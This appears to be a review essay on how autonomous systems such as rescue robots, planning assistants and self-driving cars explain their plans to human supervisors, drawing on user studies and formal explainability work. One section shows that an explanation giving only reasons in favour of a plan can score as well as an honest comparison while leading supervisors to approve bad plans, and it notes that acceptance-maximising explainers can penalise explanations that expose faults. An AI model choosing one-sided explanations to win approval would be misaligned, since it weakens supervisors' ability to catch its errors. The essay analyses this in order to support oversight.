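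The experiment suggests a sensible compromise, although it did not compare explaining in advance with explaining along the way. Before setting off, the robot reports the total time, the main risks and any step it can't undo. It then saves the reasons for individual actions until they matter. Waiting can also help people remember the reasons. *Efficiently Explained*, which models the passengers of self-driving cars, notes that later events can displace an early explanation from working memory. But without an explanation, passengers may start scanning the road for the reason behind an unfamiliar manoeuvre, which is also tiring.

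### Whether an explanation is worth the delay

According to *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026), a review of the field, a system should ideally detect for itself when something relevant to its user has happened and explain it. This would help the supervisors in the map experiment who did not ask for explanations when they should have. But a system that explains every relevant event may take up time its supervisor needs to act.

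*Explanations for Human-on-the-loop* (Li, Adepu and colleagues, 2020) treats explaining to the supervisor, the person "on the loop", as one of the actions a system can choose. Each possible explanation has content (what it tells the supervisor), an effect (how it changes the supervisor's ability to act well) and a cost, which includes delay and the possibility that the supervisor will make a bad judgement.

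Li and colleagues weighed these using PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. It takes a model that assigns a probability to each possible event and a value to each outcome, then calculates which choices give the highest expected value. It covers every possible course of events in the model instead of simulating a sample of them.

A single decision is simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose the rescue robot is about to enter the narrow passage, and there is a 90% chance that its plan is sound. Going ahead is worth 100 points if the plan is sound and 0 if it is bad, because a bad plan leaves the robot stuck. If the supervisor stops the robot and takes over, the outcome is worth 40 points either way. An explanation takes 20 seconds, and each second of delay subtracts 0.3 points, so explaining lowers the score by 6 points.

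Without an explanation, suppose the supervisor approves 70% of sound plans and stops 50% of bad ones. The expected value is

0.9 × (0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 40) + 0.1 × (0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 0) = 75.8.

The table compares this with two explanations. One gives the times and risks of both the robot's route and the main alternative. The other gives only reasons in favour of the robot's route.

| | Sound plans approved | Bad plans stopped | Expected value | Value after the delay |
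|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70% | 50% | 75.8 | 75.8 |
| Comparison of routes | 95% | 80% | 90.5 | 84.5 |
| Reasons in favour only | 99% | 20% | 90.3 | 84.3 |

The robot should give the comparison because it adds 14.7 points before accounting for the delay, enough to justify any delay under 49 seconds. An experienced supervisor might already approve 95% of sound plans and stop 75% of bad ones. If the comparison raised these figures to 97% and 80%, it would add only 1.3 points, and the robot should skip it to save the 20 seconds.

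The one-sided explanation in the bottom row of the table is more worrying. With it, the supervisor approves four out of five bad plans, yet its value is almost as high as the comparison's. Most plans are sound, so an explanation gains value by getting them approved. If the robot thinks its plan has a 95% chance of being sound, the one-sided explanation has the higher value, 88.8 to 87.8. A robot with a wrong map may well be too confident, and the supervisor is there partly to catch such errors. Designers could avoid this by setting a much heavier penalty for failure, or by ruling out explanations that make supervisors worse at stopping bad plans.

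The answer also depends on figures that are hard to get. A designer can time an explanation, but needs an experiment like Garlan's to find out how it changes people's decisions. In *Model-Based Explanation For Human-in-the-Loop Security*, Garlan and Schmerl (2020) say that the choice depends on knowing the operator's capability. They illustrate the method with a news website that may be under a denial-of-service attack, in which attackers flood a site with requests. Li, Cámara and colleagues (2020) set out this version of the method in *Reasoning about When to Provide Explanation for Human-in-the-loop Self-Adaptive Systems*. The operator does part of the work, such as physical changes that the software can't make, and an explanation is valuable if it helps the operator do that work.

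Later studies extended the approach. Alharbi, Huang and Garlan (2021), in *A Probabilistic Model for Personality Trait Focused Explainability*, added the operator's personality. Li, Cámara and colleagues (2021), in *Hey! Preparing Humans to do Tasks in Self-adaptive Systems*, considered a less demanding message, a notification that prepares a person for a coming task. Their software decides when and in what form to send it. Their example is people and robots delivering goods together. The rescue robot could similarly warn its supervisor a minute ahead that it will need a decision at the narrow passage, leaving the supervisor more of the half-minute to decide.

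### COMPASS and the user's hidden state

The effect of an explanation also depends on whether the supervisor is paying attention, which a system can't observe directly. *Mind the Prompt* (Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues, 2026) presents COMPASS, a prototype that chooses how a language model should explain a task plan to a particular user. It picks the level of detail (long or concise), the tone (technical or casual) and the format (a step-by-step list, a paragraph or bullet points), then writes these choices into the language model's instructions.

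COMPASS makes the choice with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model for making decisions when the true state is hidden and only clues are available. The hidden state is the user's real level of attention and understanding, for example low, medium or high. The clue is the level that a separate program predicts, perhaps from eye movements, heart rate or how the person uses the software. The POMDP contains the probability of each combination of true and predicted levels for three kinds of user: AI experts, experts in finance or administration, and non-experts. Vázquez and colleagues assume that such a program is available and did not build one.

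The user's reactions come in separately. COMPASS counts how often users of each kind have accepted and rejected explanations with each setting, and estimates the acceptance rate as

r = (accepted + 1) / (accepted + rejected + 2).

The value of a setting is then

5 + κ × 15 × r^0.88,

where κ is 1 if the setting suits the user's true state, 0.75 if it partly suits it and 0.5 if it doesn't. The exponent comes from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people value gains and losses, and makes improvements to unpopular settings count for slightly more.

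Suppose AI experts have accepted 29 long explanations and rejected 8, so that r is 30/39, or 77%. A long explanation is then worth 16.9 to an attentive expert and 11.0 to an inattentive one. If r is 60% for concise explanations, which suit inattentive users better, they are worth 14.6 to an inattentive expert and 9.8 to an attentive one. Because the expert's attention is uncertain, COMPASS weights these values by the probability of each attention level. At a 50% chance of low attention, the long explanation is worth more, at 13.9 compared with 12.2. Once that chance passes about 66%, COMPASS switches to the concise one.

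Vázquez and colleagues prefer a POMDP to simpler methods partly because it can represent how a choice affects the user's later state. In their published model, though, the software's choices don't change the user's attention or understanding, and each setting contributes its value separately. Finding the best policy therefore only requires comparing weighted averages like these.

The bigger problem for supervision is that COMPASS maximises acceptance. A supervisor might reject an explanation because it shows that the plan is bad, and COMPASS would then count the rejection against the settings that made the fault clear. Its only feedback is "accept" or "reject", so it can't distinguish this from a rejection because the explanation was confusing.

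### What 32 people thought of the explanations

One case study was set on a construction site with ten rooms, where three robots and a human worker had to prepare foundations, install wiring and plumbing, and finish the rooms. The other was set on a farm. In both, a language model turned a written description of the problem into input for conventional planning software, which made the plans.

That first step can go wrong. On 20 variants of the construction problem, input from DeepSeek-V3.2 always led to a workable plan, but input from GPT-5 and from Gemini 2.5 Pro did so only four times each. Vázquez and colleagues blame incomplete descriptions, such as one in which nobody on the team could do the finishing work, and suggest that a person check that nothing is missing. If all three models received the same descriptions, DeepSeek may have added details that weren't in them, and COMPASS could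 then clearly explain a plan for the wrong problem.

The researchers demonstrated how COMPASS adapts its explanations at the construction site. It gave a non-expert a casual summary as a list, then gave an AI expert a detailed technical paragraph. After other experts had rejected many paragraphs, COMPASS switched the expert to a step-by-step list. At the end of a long working day, when the expert's predicted attention was lower, it switched to concise bullet points. The researchers supplied the feedback and attention levels themselves, so the demonstration shows that the software responds to its inputs as intended, but not that the changes help a tired expert.

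The user study didn't test that either. Its 32 participants were 15 AI experts, 13 non-experts and only 4 experts in finance or management. For each case study, they read an explanation that used the settings COMPASS had chosen for their group, and rated its detail, tone and format from 1 to 5. They then picked the settings they preferred and rated a second explanation that used those. Participants therefore made the choice that COMPASS is meant to make for them, and the study didn't measure their attention.

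Of the 192 pairs of ratings across both case studies, the second rating was higher in 85, the same in 54 and lower in 53. AI experts' ratings of the format showed the clearest gain, rising in 20 of 30 pairs and falling in 3. But the first questions asked how appropriate each feature was, while the later ones asked whether it was better than before, so the two sets of ratings don't measure quite the same thing. Someone who gave the first tone a 5 and found the second equally good might well have answered 3, which would count as a fall.

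Most participants also said that the second explanation helped them understand the plan better. No one tested whether it had, and the *Ms. Pacman* experiment gives reason to be wary of such reports. Participants read the second explanation after the first, so they may have understood the plan better just because they had read about it twice.

People barely noticed some of the settings. In the construction study, 12 of the 19 people who received a "high detail" explanation called it a summary. In a separate survey, five computer scientists read all 72 explanations, covering every combination of settings, and guessed which of three audiences each was for. They were right about half the time for the building site and 62% of the time for the farm, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. On the farm, they recognised only 23% of the explanations meant for non-experts. Vázquez and colleagues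 suspect this was because terms such as "Pareto optimality" carried over from the plans into explanations for people who had no use for them.

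## Choosing how much to say and in what form

Two explanations can both be entirely true and still differ greatly in how hard they are to follow. The robot can give two reasons or ten, mention "an obstacle" or "a fallen steel beam", and present the facts as a list, a chart or a sentence. COMPASS chooses among such options by counting which ones people accept. Experiments that change one property at a time can show which ones people can actually use. (Simplifying an explanation until parts of it are no longer accurate is a separate problem.)

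### What slows people down

Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, studied decision sets, lists of if-then rules that the reader scans for one that applies. The rules described what fictional aliens liked to eat or which medicines they needed, so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. Participants saw observations about an alien, its rules and a recommended meal or treatment, then judged whether the recommendation followed from the rules.

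The researchers varied the number of rules (2, 6 or 10), the number of foods or drugs in each conclusion (2 or 5), how often the same condition came up (1 to 5 times), and the number of new concepts (1 to 5). A new concept combined several conditions. For one alien, for example, "checking the news or coughing" counted as "windy". Some explanations defined the concept on its own line and used its name in the rules, while others spelled out the conditions wherever the concept applied.

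*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up from the same group, used slightly different ranges and added two tasks. One was forward simulation, and in the other, participants judged whether changing one observation would change whether the recommendation suited the alien.

The table shows how many seconds each change added to the time people took to answer correctly.

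| Change | 2018, meals | 2018, medicines | 2019, meals | 2019, medicines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more rule | 3.8 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more item in each conclusion | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more new concept | 8.4 | 4.6 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Defining concepts on their own lines | 15.3 | 11.8 | 7.9 | 13.0 |
| One more repetition of a condition | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

New concepts slowed people most. In the 2019 study, going from one concept to five added about 24 seconds, while going from two rules to ten added only 8 or 9. In the 2018 study, eight extra rules added 26 to 30 seconds, so length slowed people about as much as new concepts did. Repeating a condition had the smallest effect over the range tested in 2019, too small to distinguish from chance.

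People were faster when the rules spelled out a concept each time than when they used a name for it, though both groups of researchers had expected names to help. A reader who comes across "windy" has to find the definition, check it against the observations and return to the rule. Every alien was also new, so nobody could learn a definition once and reuse it. A rescue supervisor who uses the term "strain level" every day would not have to look it up. Lage and colleagues cite earlier work in which intermediate concepts that people recognised sometimes made predictions faster.

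### When lost seconds become wrong answers

Both papers report that these changes had little effect on accuracy. That is true of the 2019 results, where none of the changes had a reliable effect, but less clearly true of the 2018 results. Narayanan and colleagues call the 2018 figures logistic-regression weights, but the margins of error are too small for that, given the number of answers. The figures make sense as changes in the share of correct answers, which would mean that going from two rules to ten lowered accuracy by about 9 percentage points for meals and 14 for medicines. Oddly, four extra concepts would then have raised it by 9 and 17 points. Only the results for medicines remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that some kinds of difficulty may make people concentrate harder.

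The instructions help explain why speed changed more than accuracy. The researchers told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, and set no short deadline, so anyone who found the rules difficult could take longer. The researchers also dropped anyone who failed the practice questions, which removed the people most likely to make mistakes and left 452 of 600 participants in 2018 and 367 of 900 in 2019.

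The rescue supervisor has only 30 seconds to check an explanation. If supervisors' checking times are normally distributed with a mean of 22 seconds and a standard deviation of 6 seconds, about 91% finish in time. If two new concepts add 6 seconds each, the mean rises to 34 seconds and only about 25% finish. An experiment without a deadline would show a 12-second delay and no loss of accuracy, but most supervisors working under the real deadline would be guessing.

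Difficulty also depends on the kind of question. In a 2019 study, people took 9 to 21 seconds longer to judge the effect of a changed observation than to predict a recommendation, and they made more mistakes. Supervisors often need to judge such changes, such as whether the route would still be safe if the strain reading were wrong. If the robot can predict the question, it could compute the answer and include it in the explanation.

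In all three tasks, participants checked whether a recommendation agreed with the explanation and did not have to notice errors in the rules themselves.

### Two reasons or four

*Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (Rachmut, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) examines explanation length in a more familiar setting. In these problems, several software agents, each of which may represent a person, agree on a joint solution with the lowest total cost. When a user asks why the system chose one schedule over another, the software lists the costs of the user's alternative, starting with the highest, and stops as soon as they add up to at least the full cost of the chosen schedule. The explanation contains just enough to justify the choice, like a minimally complete explanation in model reconciliation.

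Their user study involved two meetings and four people, who rated each time slot from 1 (strongly positive) to 7 (strongly negative). The ratings for the system's schedule totaled 10. The user asked why the meetings couldn't be earlier. Together, the explanations shown to participants reveal every rating for the earlier schedule.

| | First meeting at noon | Second meeting in the afternoon |
|---|---|---|
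| The user | 4 | 2 |
| Bob | 7 | 4 |
| Charlie | 3 | – |
| David | – | 2 |

The short explanation used two of these ratings, Bob's 7 and the user's 4, to show that the alternative would total at least 11. One longer version used three ratings to reach 11, and another used four. The researchers analysed answers from 127 people, who each compared the short explanation with one of the longer ones.

| Comparison | Found the short one easier to understand | Would give the short one to someone else |
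|---|---|---|
| Two reasons or three | 41 of 64 (64%) | 41 of 64 (64%) |
| Two reasons or four | 51 of 63 (81%) | 49 of 63 (78%) |

People clearly preferred the short explanation, and the preference was stronger when the alternative was longer. Rachmut and colleagues had also predicted that people would understand the short explanation better, and they treat the results as support for both predictions. But they only asked which explanation *seemed* easier to understand. The study checked that participants understood the scenario, but it didn't test what they learned from either explanation. In the *Ms. Pacman* experiment, such impressions were a poor guide to understanding.

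The short version differed from the longer ones in more than length. It covered one meeting instead of two, and it included Bob's 7, the strongest single objection, which both longer versions left out. People may have preferred it because it showed one obvious obstacle, rather than because it had fewer numbers. All the versions began with the same six ratings for the system's schedule, so participants were comparing eight numbers with nine or ten.

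The short explanation also leaves out the alternative's full cost, which a supervisor might want to know. That cost is 22, more than twice that of the chosen schedule, but someone told that it is "at least 11" could think the choice was close. The explanation also depends on Bob's rating for noon. If his real rating were 5, the two reasons would add up to 9 and no longer justify a schedule that costs 10, even though the alternative would still cost 20. Adding four words, "and 22 in total", would show the user that the decision doesn't depend on Bob's rating.

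Sometimes the software finds that no such explanation exists, because the user's alternative is better. This can't happen if the schedule is the best possible, but large problems often require methods that find a good schedule but not necessarily the best one. In tests on ten-agent scheduling problems, Rachmut and colleagues used schedules that no single change could improve. When a query contained the best alternative values for three variables at once, the software could justify its schedule in only 86% of cases. In the rest, the right response was to change the schedule. The software should tell the supervisor plainly when it can't justify its schedule.

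### The same advice as a chart, rules or text

Designers must also choose a format. *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do* (Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues, 2025) tested three formats with 213 people who adjusted the settings of a simulated egg cooker. An optimiser, software that searches for good settings by trying some and learning from the results, had suggested values for six parameters, such as the egg's mass and the altitude. Some of the values were slightly off. Participants had five attempts to make a perfect soft-boiled egg.

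Each participant first cooked three eggs with only the suggested values, then three more with an explanation of which parameters to leave alone, which to adjust and what ranges to try. A third of the participants saw the explanation as a bar chart, a third as rules and a third as text.

People produced 344 perfect eggs out of 639 with an explanation and 185 out of 639 without one. Ratings on the NASA-TLX workload scales also changed.

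| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 64.8 | 58.6 |
| Effort | 64.3 | 57.7 |
| Frustration | 49.3 | 41.6 |
| Performance | 37.4 | 54.4 |

The drops in mental demand and effort were statistically significant, but the overall workload score did not change significantly. The scoring of the performance scale may explain this. A higher number on that scale normally means worse performance, but Chakraborty and colleagues treat the rise as an improvement. If they averaged the scale in without reversing it, the rise would have cancelled most of the reductions on the other scales. Assuming physical demand and time pressure stayed the same, the overall score would have fallen by less than 1 point without the reversal and by about 6 points with it.

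Participants always cooked eggs without explanations first, so some of the improvement probably came from practice. The explanations also worked partly as instructions. A participant who read "adjust the mass to between 70 and 74" had fewer settings to try, whether or not they understood the cooker. Participants rated their understanding higher with explanations, but Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that success with the eggs may have influenced those ratings.

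The three formats led to similar success rates, numbers of attempts and workload ratings. That rules out a very large difference, but with 71 people per format the study would miss a ten-point difference in success about half the time. The explanations were also short and contained nearly the same information. Format could matter more when supervisors have to compare nine routes, because a chart can show which total is lowest without making them read every one. Chakraborty and colleagues did not record how long people took, so the results can't show which format suits someone in a hurry.

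### More detail for clinicians

The egg study suggests that people can find a task less demanding even when they receive more information. A smaller study with clinicians found no such benefit. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) asked 28 healthcare professionals, mostly radiologists, to judge ultrasound images of breast tissue. After a round without help, participants received an AI system's diagnosis alone. Later rounds added first the probabilities for the three possible diagnoses, then the suspected location of the tumour, then areas of high and low confidence within that location.

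None of the additions significantly changed mental demand compared with the diagnosis alone. Stress rose by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale when the system added the tumour's location, but the increase was smaller and no longer significant when it added more detail. Because everyone went through the rounds in the same order, the effect of the extra detail is hard to separate from the effects of practice and fatigue.

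Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the conflict with the egg study. Extra information about the cooker narrowed the search, so participants had less to do. A highlighted area on a scan gives a clinician one more claim to check against the image without making the diagnosis any easier. The measures also differ. Rezaeian and colleagues used one five-point question for mental demand, and with 28 people they could easily have missed a modest change. Time pressure can't account for the difference, because neither study imposed a short deadline.

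Rezaeian and colleagues also conclude that high confidence scores made clinicians rely too much on the system, but their figures don't support this well. Clinicians were 1.5 percentage points less accurate with a high score than with no score (p = 0.020), and 8.7 points less accurate with a low score (p = 0.675). For both p-values to be right, one margin of error would have to be about thirty times the other. If the two p-values were accidentally swapped, the margins would be almost identical, and the reliable result would be that clinicians did worse when the system reported low confidence, perhaps because those images were harder.

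### Grouping details under larger steps

A robot can group details under a heading instead of leaving them out. Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama built a method for this, called hierarchical explanation, and tested it in the earthquake scenario. For example, when a power cut has locked a door that has a PIN pad and put the lift out of service, the robot can report the three facts separately, or say that the power is out and add the details only if the person needs them.

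The software works on two levels. The lower level contains individual facts and the actions they affect. The upper level contains "options", a reinforcement-learning term for bundles of steps that the software can treat as one step. In the earthquake scenario, 13 detailed changes fall under five options. This makes it much simpler to choose what to explain, because ten possible changes to the building can occur in 1,024 combinations, while five options can occur in only 32.

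To build an explanation, the software starts with its estimate of the person's beliefs. It chooses the option with the highest learned value among those it has not yet explained, updates the estimate and works out what plan the person would now expect. It repeats these steps until that plan matches the robot's.

It learns the values with SARSA, a standard reinforcement-learning method. Let Q(s, o) be the value of explaining option o when the person's beliefs are in state s. After each trial step, the software updates it:

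Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α[r + γQ(s′, o′) − Q(s, o)].

Here r is the reward for the step, s′ and o′ are the next state and option, α sets how fast the software learns, and γ makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the heading "the power is out" has a value of 0.4 and earns no reward itself, but leads to an option worth 0.8. With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the option it leads to raises its value to 0.4 + 0.5 × (0.72 − 0.4) = 0.56.

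The reward is 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, so γ gives shorter explanations a higher value. With γ = 0.9, an explanation that reaches the goal in four steps is worth 0.9³, or about 0.73, and one that takes nine steps is worth about 0.43. The designers supply the headings, and the software learns from people's examples which headings those people prefer.

When Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama compared methods, the grouped explanations had the highest accuracy and the lowest ratings for mental demand and time pressure. People given them questioned 3.2 of the robot's actions on average, compared with 4.7 when the explanation was spread out over time. There were three random actions to find, but an average close to three doesn't show that people found them, because the researchers report only how many actions people questioned, not whether these were the random ones. A person who questioned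 three sensible actions and missed all the random ones would have the same count as someone who found all three.

The accuracy score of 94.4% means that the software's output matched 51 of the 54 responses. This is evidence that the software predicted people's answers, but it doesn't directly test their understanding. The paper also counts faster computation as a sign of lower mental effort, although computation time only measures how long the software takes. The computation took 25 seconds on average, which would leave the rescue supervisor five seconds to read the result.

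These findings seem to contradict the alien experiments, in which named concepts slowed people down. The results probably differ because people in those experiments had to look up what the names meant. "Windy" meant nothing useful without its definition, and the researchers made sure that every definition was needed. "Power cut" is already familiar, so someone who hears it can guess that the lift won't work. A heading saves effort when the supervisor knows what it means and often doesn't need to read further.

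Grouping details under a heading can also lead people to guess wrongly. Some electronic locks open when the power fails, but in this building the power cut locks a door. A person who hears only the heading might plan to go through that door. The robot should therefore report any detail the person would not expect from the heading, even when it groups the others.

### "Vehicle" or "van"

An explanation can also become more general without becoming shorter. "Vehicle ahead" has as many words as "van ahead" but commits the speaker to less. *A transparency paradox?*, an Oxford-led study by Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), tested how the generality of explanations affects people in a self-driving car. Thirty-nine participants wore virtual-reality headsets for three simulated rides of about four minutes each, during which the car announced what it saw and why it acted.

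In one ride the announcements were vague, calling a cyclist a "vehicle", a pedestrian a "road user" and a traffic light a "traffic sign". In the other two they were specific but sometimes wrong, for example calling a car a van. One of these rides had a mistake in 1 of 22 announcements, and the other had mistakes in 12 of 24. The mistakes never affected the driving, and the car obeyed the rules and avoided collisions on every ride.

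Participants rated their feelings from 1 to 7. They also pressed a button whenever the car made them feel confused, anxious or unsafe.

| Announcements | Felt safe | Felt anxious | Wanted to take over | Button presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 4.89 | 2.81 | 2.79 | 2.3 |
| Specific, 5% wrong | 4.93 | 2.79 | 3.31 | 1.6 |
| Specific, 50% wrong | 3.86 | 3.93 | 3.87 | 4.9 |

Omeiza and colleagues had expected people to feel safer with the vague announcements, because these hid the car's mistakes, but they found no evidence of this. People felt about as safe and calm when the announcements were specific and contained only one mistake. When half of the specific announcements were wrong, people were clearly more anxious than on either of the other rides, and felt less safe than on the ride with one mistake. They also wanted to take over more than with the vague announcements, but not reliably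 more than on the ride with one mistake.

Participants' comments fit these ratings. Six called the vague announcements unintelligible and five called them vague. Ten found the mostly correct ones plausible, while 25 described the error-filled ones as implausible. Some found the specific announcements wordy or repetitive, so good wording may not make up for too many announcements.

The participants were passengers who could not take control, and the explanations that suit them may not suit a supervisor. A passenger in a car that drives well gains little from learning that it has mistaken a van for a bus. For a supervisor, a car that misidentifies half the objects it detects has a serious fault, and anxiety is a reasonable response even if the car hasn't yet made a driving error. Omeiza and colleagues make a similar distinction, and suggest that such information could help remote operators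 recognise when to take over and help developers improve the car.

The vague announcements were not false, since a van and a car are both vehicles. But they would have been true whether the autonomous car recognised objects well or badly, so they could not help anyone judge how well it did so. "Van ahead" accurately reported what the autonomous car had detected, and a person looking through the windscreen could see that the detection was wrong.

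### Short explanations and rare failures

One objection to short explanations is that they leave out what a supervisor needs when something unusual goes wrong. A robot might report that a corridor floor is weak but omit that its strain sensor last passed a check two years ago. This omission usually makes no difference, but if the sensor has failed, the supervisor needs that fact to judge whether to trust the report.

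Longer explanations don't reliably help. Narayanan and colleagues cite a study of clinical decision-support systems in which very detailed explanations increased trust but led people to rely on the system too much. Short explanations, or none, prevented over-reliance but reduced trust. They also cite a study of a recommendation system in which complete explanations helped people form an accurate picture of how it worked. Both findings can be right because they concern different outcomes. Detail can teach someone how a system usually works, but a large amount of it can also make a particular piece of bad advice look well founded.

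Reading every fact also takes considerable time. Suppose 30 facts could each reveal a failure, and each matters on one run in 500. If the facts are independent, then on about 94% of runs none of them matters. At the 1.0 to 3.8 seconds per extra rule measured in the alien experiments, reading all 30 would take between half a minute and nearly two minutes. The rescue supervisor would spend all the available time on facts that are usually irrelevant, and might still miss a relevant one.

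A better approach is to let the situation determine what the robot includes. It can mention the sensor's last check only when a new one is overdue. It can also test whether its choice depends on a single uncertain fact. If a slightly lower strain reading would make the corridor the best route, the supervisor needs to know that. If the loading bay would still be best, the robot can say so briefly, as the scheduling software could have done by giving the full cost of 22. The robot can provide further details on request, but it shouldn't wait for a request to reveal warning signs, since people in the map experiment often failed to ask.

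This approach can only catch failures that the robot can detect. A sensor that gives a normal-looking but false reading won't trigger a warning, and listing more readings from the same sensor won't help. The supervisor then needs a specific claim to check against an independent source. For example, "The floor is sagging by the third doorway" takes a second or two longer to read than "The route is unsafe", but the supervisor can look for the sag on the robot's camera.

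## What simplifying costs in correctness and understanding

A robot can leave out facts, reorder them or hold them back and still report only true things. Simplifying in the strict sense, however, makes an explanation shorter or smoother by making it less exact. The effects are easier to see if we start with explanations whose correctness can be stated precisely.

### Enough facts to guarantee the decision

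Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2022), in *Delivering Trustworthy AI through Formal XAI*, describe explanations that contain enough facts to guarantee a decision. Suppose a classifier makes a decision from a list of features, such as sensor readings. A set of those features explains the decision if keeping their values fixed guarantees the same decision, whatever values the other features take. Removing any one feature from the set must also break the guarantee. Researchers call such a set an abductive explanation.

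To find a minimal set of features that guarantees a decision, software starts with all the features and considers removing each in turn. It uses a logic solver to check whether any input could match the other remaining features and still get a different decision. If no such input exists, the software drops the feature.

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev argue for guaranteeing that explanations are correct with a story about two friends who apply to the same bank for a loan. The bank's software approves one and rejects the other, but gives both the same reasons: an age between 30 and 45 and an income between 50,000 and 70,000. Those reasons can't explain either decision. Widely used explanation tools that offer no guarantee had this kind of flaw up to 99.7% of the time with some datasets and models.

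Explanations that are guaranteed to be correct can be too long to use. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev cite George Miller's 1956 psychology paper on "the magical number seven", about how few items people can handle at once. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) also warns that formal explanations often exceed human cognitive limits.

One response is to keep the guarantee but search for a shorter set. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) points out that one decision can have several abductive explanations of different sizes. Suppose a robot halts if alarm A is on, or if B and C are both on, and all three are on. Naming A is enough, but software that tries to delete A first will succeed, leaving B and C as the explanation. Finding the smallest set means searching among all the possible ones, which is usually much harder. The search may also shorten explanations only slightly,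 since Marques-Silva and Ignatiev report that experiments have not found large reductions in length.

### Four alarms and a chosen probability

Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, studied a looser requirement. The named facts only have to settle the decision with a probability of at least δ, which the designer chooses:

P(same decision | the named facts keep their values) ≥ δ.

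Setting δ to 100% brings back the guarantee.

Suppose a robot halts when at least three of its four alarms are on, and all four are currently on. The alarms are independent, and each is equally likely to be on or off. If the robot explains its halt by naming only two alarms, the chance that both of the others are off is 25%, so knowing that the two named alarms are on makes a halt 75% likely. The table gives the other cases, and its last column repeats the calculation for alarms that are each on only 10% of the time.

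| Alarms named | Others that must be on | Chance of a halt, alarms on half the time | Chance of a halt, alarms on 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | None | 100% | 100% |
| Two | At least one of two | 75% | 19% |
| One | At least two of three | 50% | 3% |
| None | At least three of four | 31% | 0.4% |

Setting δ at 90% does not shorten the explanation here, because the robot still has to name three alarms. At 75% it needs to name only two, and at 30% an empty explanation meets the standard.

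The last column shows a weakness in these probabilities. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (Izza, Huang and colleagues, 2022) follows earlier work in assuming that features are independent and all their values equally likely. But real alarms are usually off, and smoke and heat alarms tend to come on together. The "75%" is therefore a share of all possible inputs, counted equally, and may be far from how often the robot would halt in practice. An explanation that names three alarms guarantees the halt whatever the real frequencies are.

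Under the looser requirement, adding a true fact to an explanation can also lower the probability of the outcome being explained, whereas a guaranteed explanation stays guaranteed when true facts are added. Suppose a robot has halted with alarms A, B and C on and D off. If it says only that A and B are on, the probability of a halt is 75%. If it adds that D is off, the halt depends only on C and the probability falls to 50%, so the supervisor has less reason to expect the halt that happened.

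The explanation "Alarms A and B are on" is true, and it misleads the supervisor only if they take it to mean that two alarms are enough to halt the robot. The robot could prevent this by adding that the two alarms make a halt 75% likely, but this would lengthen the explanation, and a probability is harder to interpret than the name of a third alarm.

An explanation can often be both short and exact. "At least three alarms are on" guarantees the halt, and the only reason the software can't give this explanation is that it has to list individual features. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev also describe contrastive explanations, which name a smallest set of features that could change the decision if their values changed. Here any two alarms form such a set, so the robot can report that it will stay halted until two of them clear. This is also exact, and it is more useful to a supervisor who wants to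 get the robot moving.

### How much length the guarantee costs

Wäldchen and colleagues proved that finding short probabilistic explanations is extremely hard in general. With 30 on-off alarms, the software may have to consider about a billion sets and, for each, count the decisions over about a billion inputs. They also proved that no reasonable approximation to the smallest set is feasible in general. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019) restates the problem in terms of information theory, which studies how much error a sender must accept to shorten a message. For yes-or-no decisions, a probability of at least δ means a distortion of at most (1 − δ)/2, so naming two of the four alarms has a distortion of 0.125.

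Izza and colleagues showed that the problem is manageable for some simpler models, such as decision trees. A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer determines the branch to follow. For these trees, they could use the deletion method by checking the probability instead of the guarantee. They tested this method and a search for the smallest set of features on seven public datasets. The table gives the average number of questions on the path through the tree and the average number of features in the smallest explanation.

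| What the tree predicts | Questions on the path | Guaranteed | At least 95% | At least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal income | 10.7 | 6.8 | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| Skin disease | 5.1 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| Chess endgames | 6.6 | 4.8 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Letters of the alphabet | 11.8 | 8.2 | 8.0 | 7.7 |
| Soybean disease | 7.3 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.1 |
| Spam email | 8.5 | 7.4 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Image texture | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

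Relaxing the guarantee to 95% halved the length of the explanation on the spam dataset. On the other datasets, even relaxing it to 90% removed fewer than two features. In five of the seven datasets, going from the full path to the guaranteed explanation shortened the explanation more than relaxing the guarantee to 90% did afterwards, though this may be partly because a path can test the same feature twice. So a designer should remove redundant parts before giving up any correctness.

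The deletion method took about a hundredth of a second. Its guaranteed explanations had, on average, at most 0.1 more features than the smallest ones, which took up to 16 seconds to find. This supports Marques-Silva and Ignatiev's doubts about searching for the smallest explanation.

The probability also has to be calculated properly. Izza and colleagues compared their method with Anchor, a popular tool that estimates the probability from samples, and set Anchor's target to 95%. When they gave Anchor samples that matched their own assumption about the inputs, its explanations reached 95% on only one of the seven datasets and averaged 32% on the image textures.

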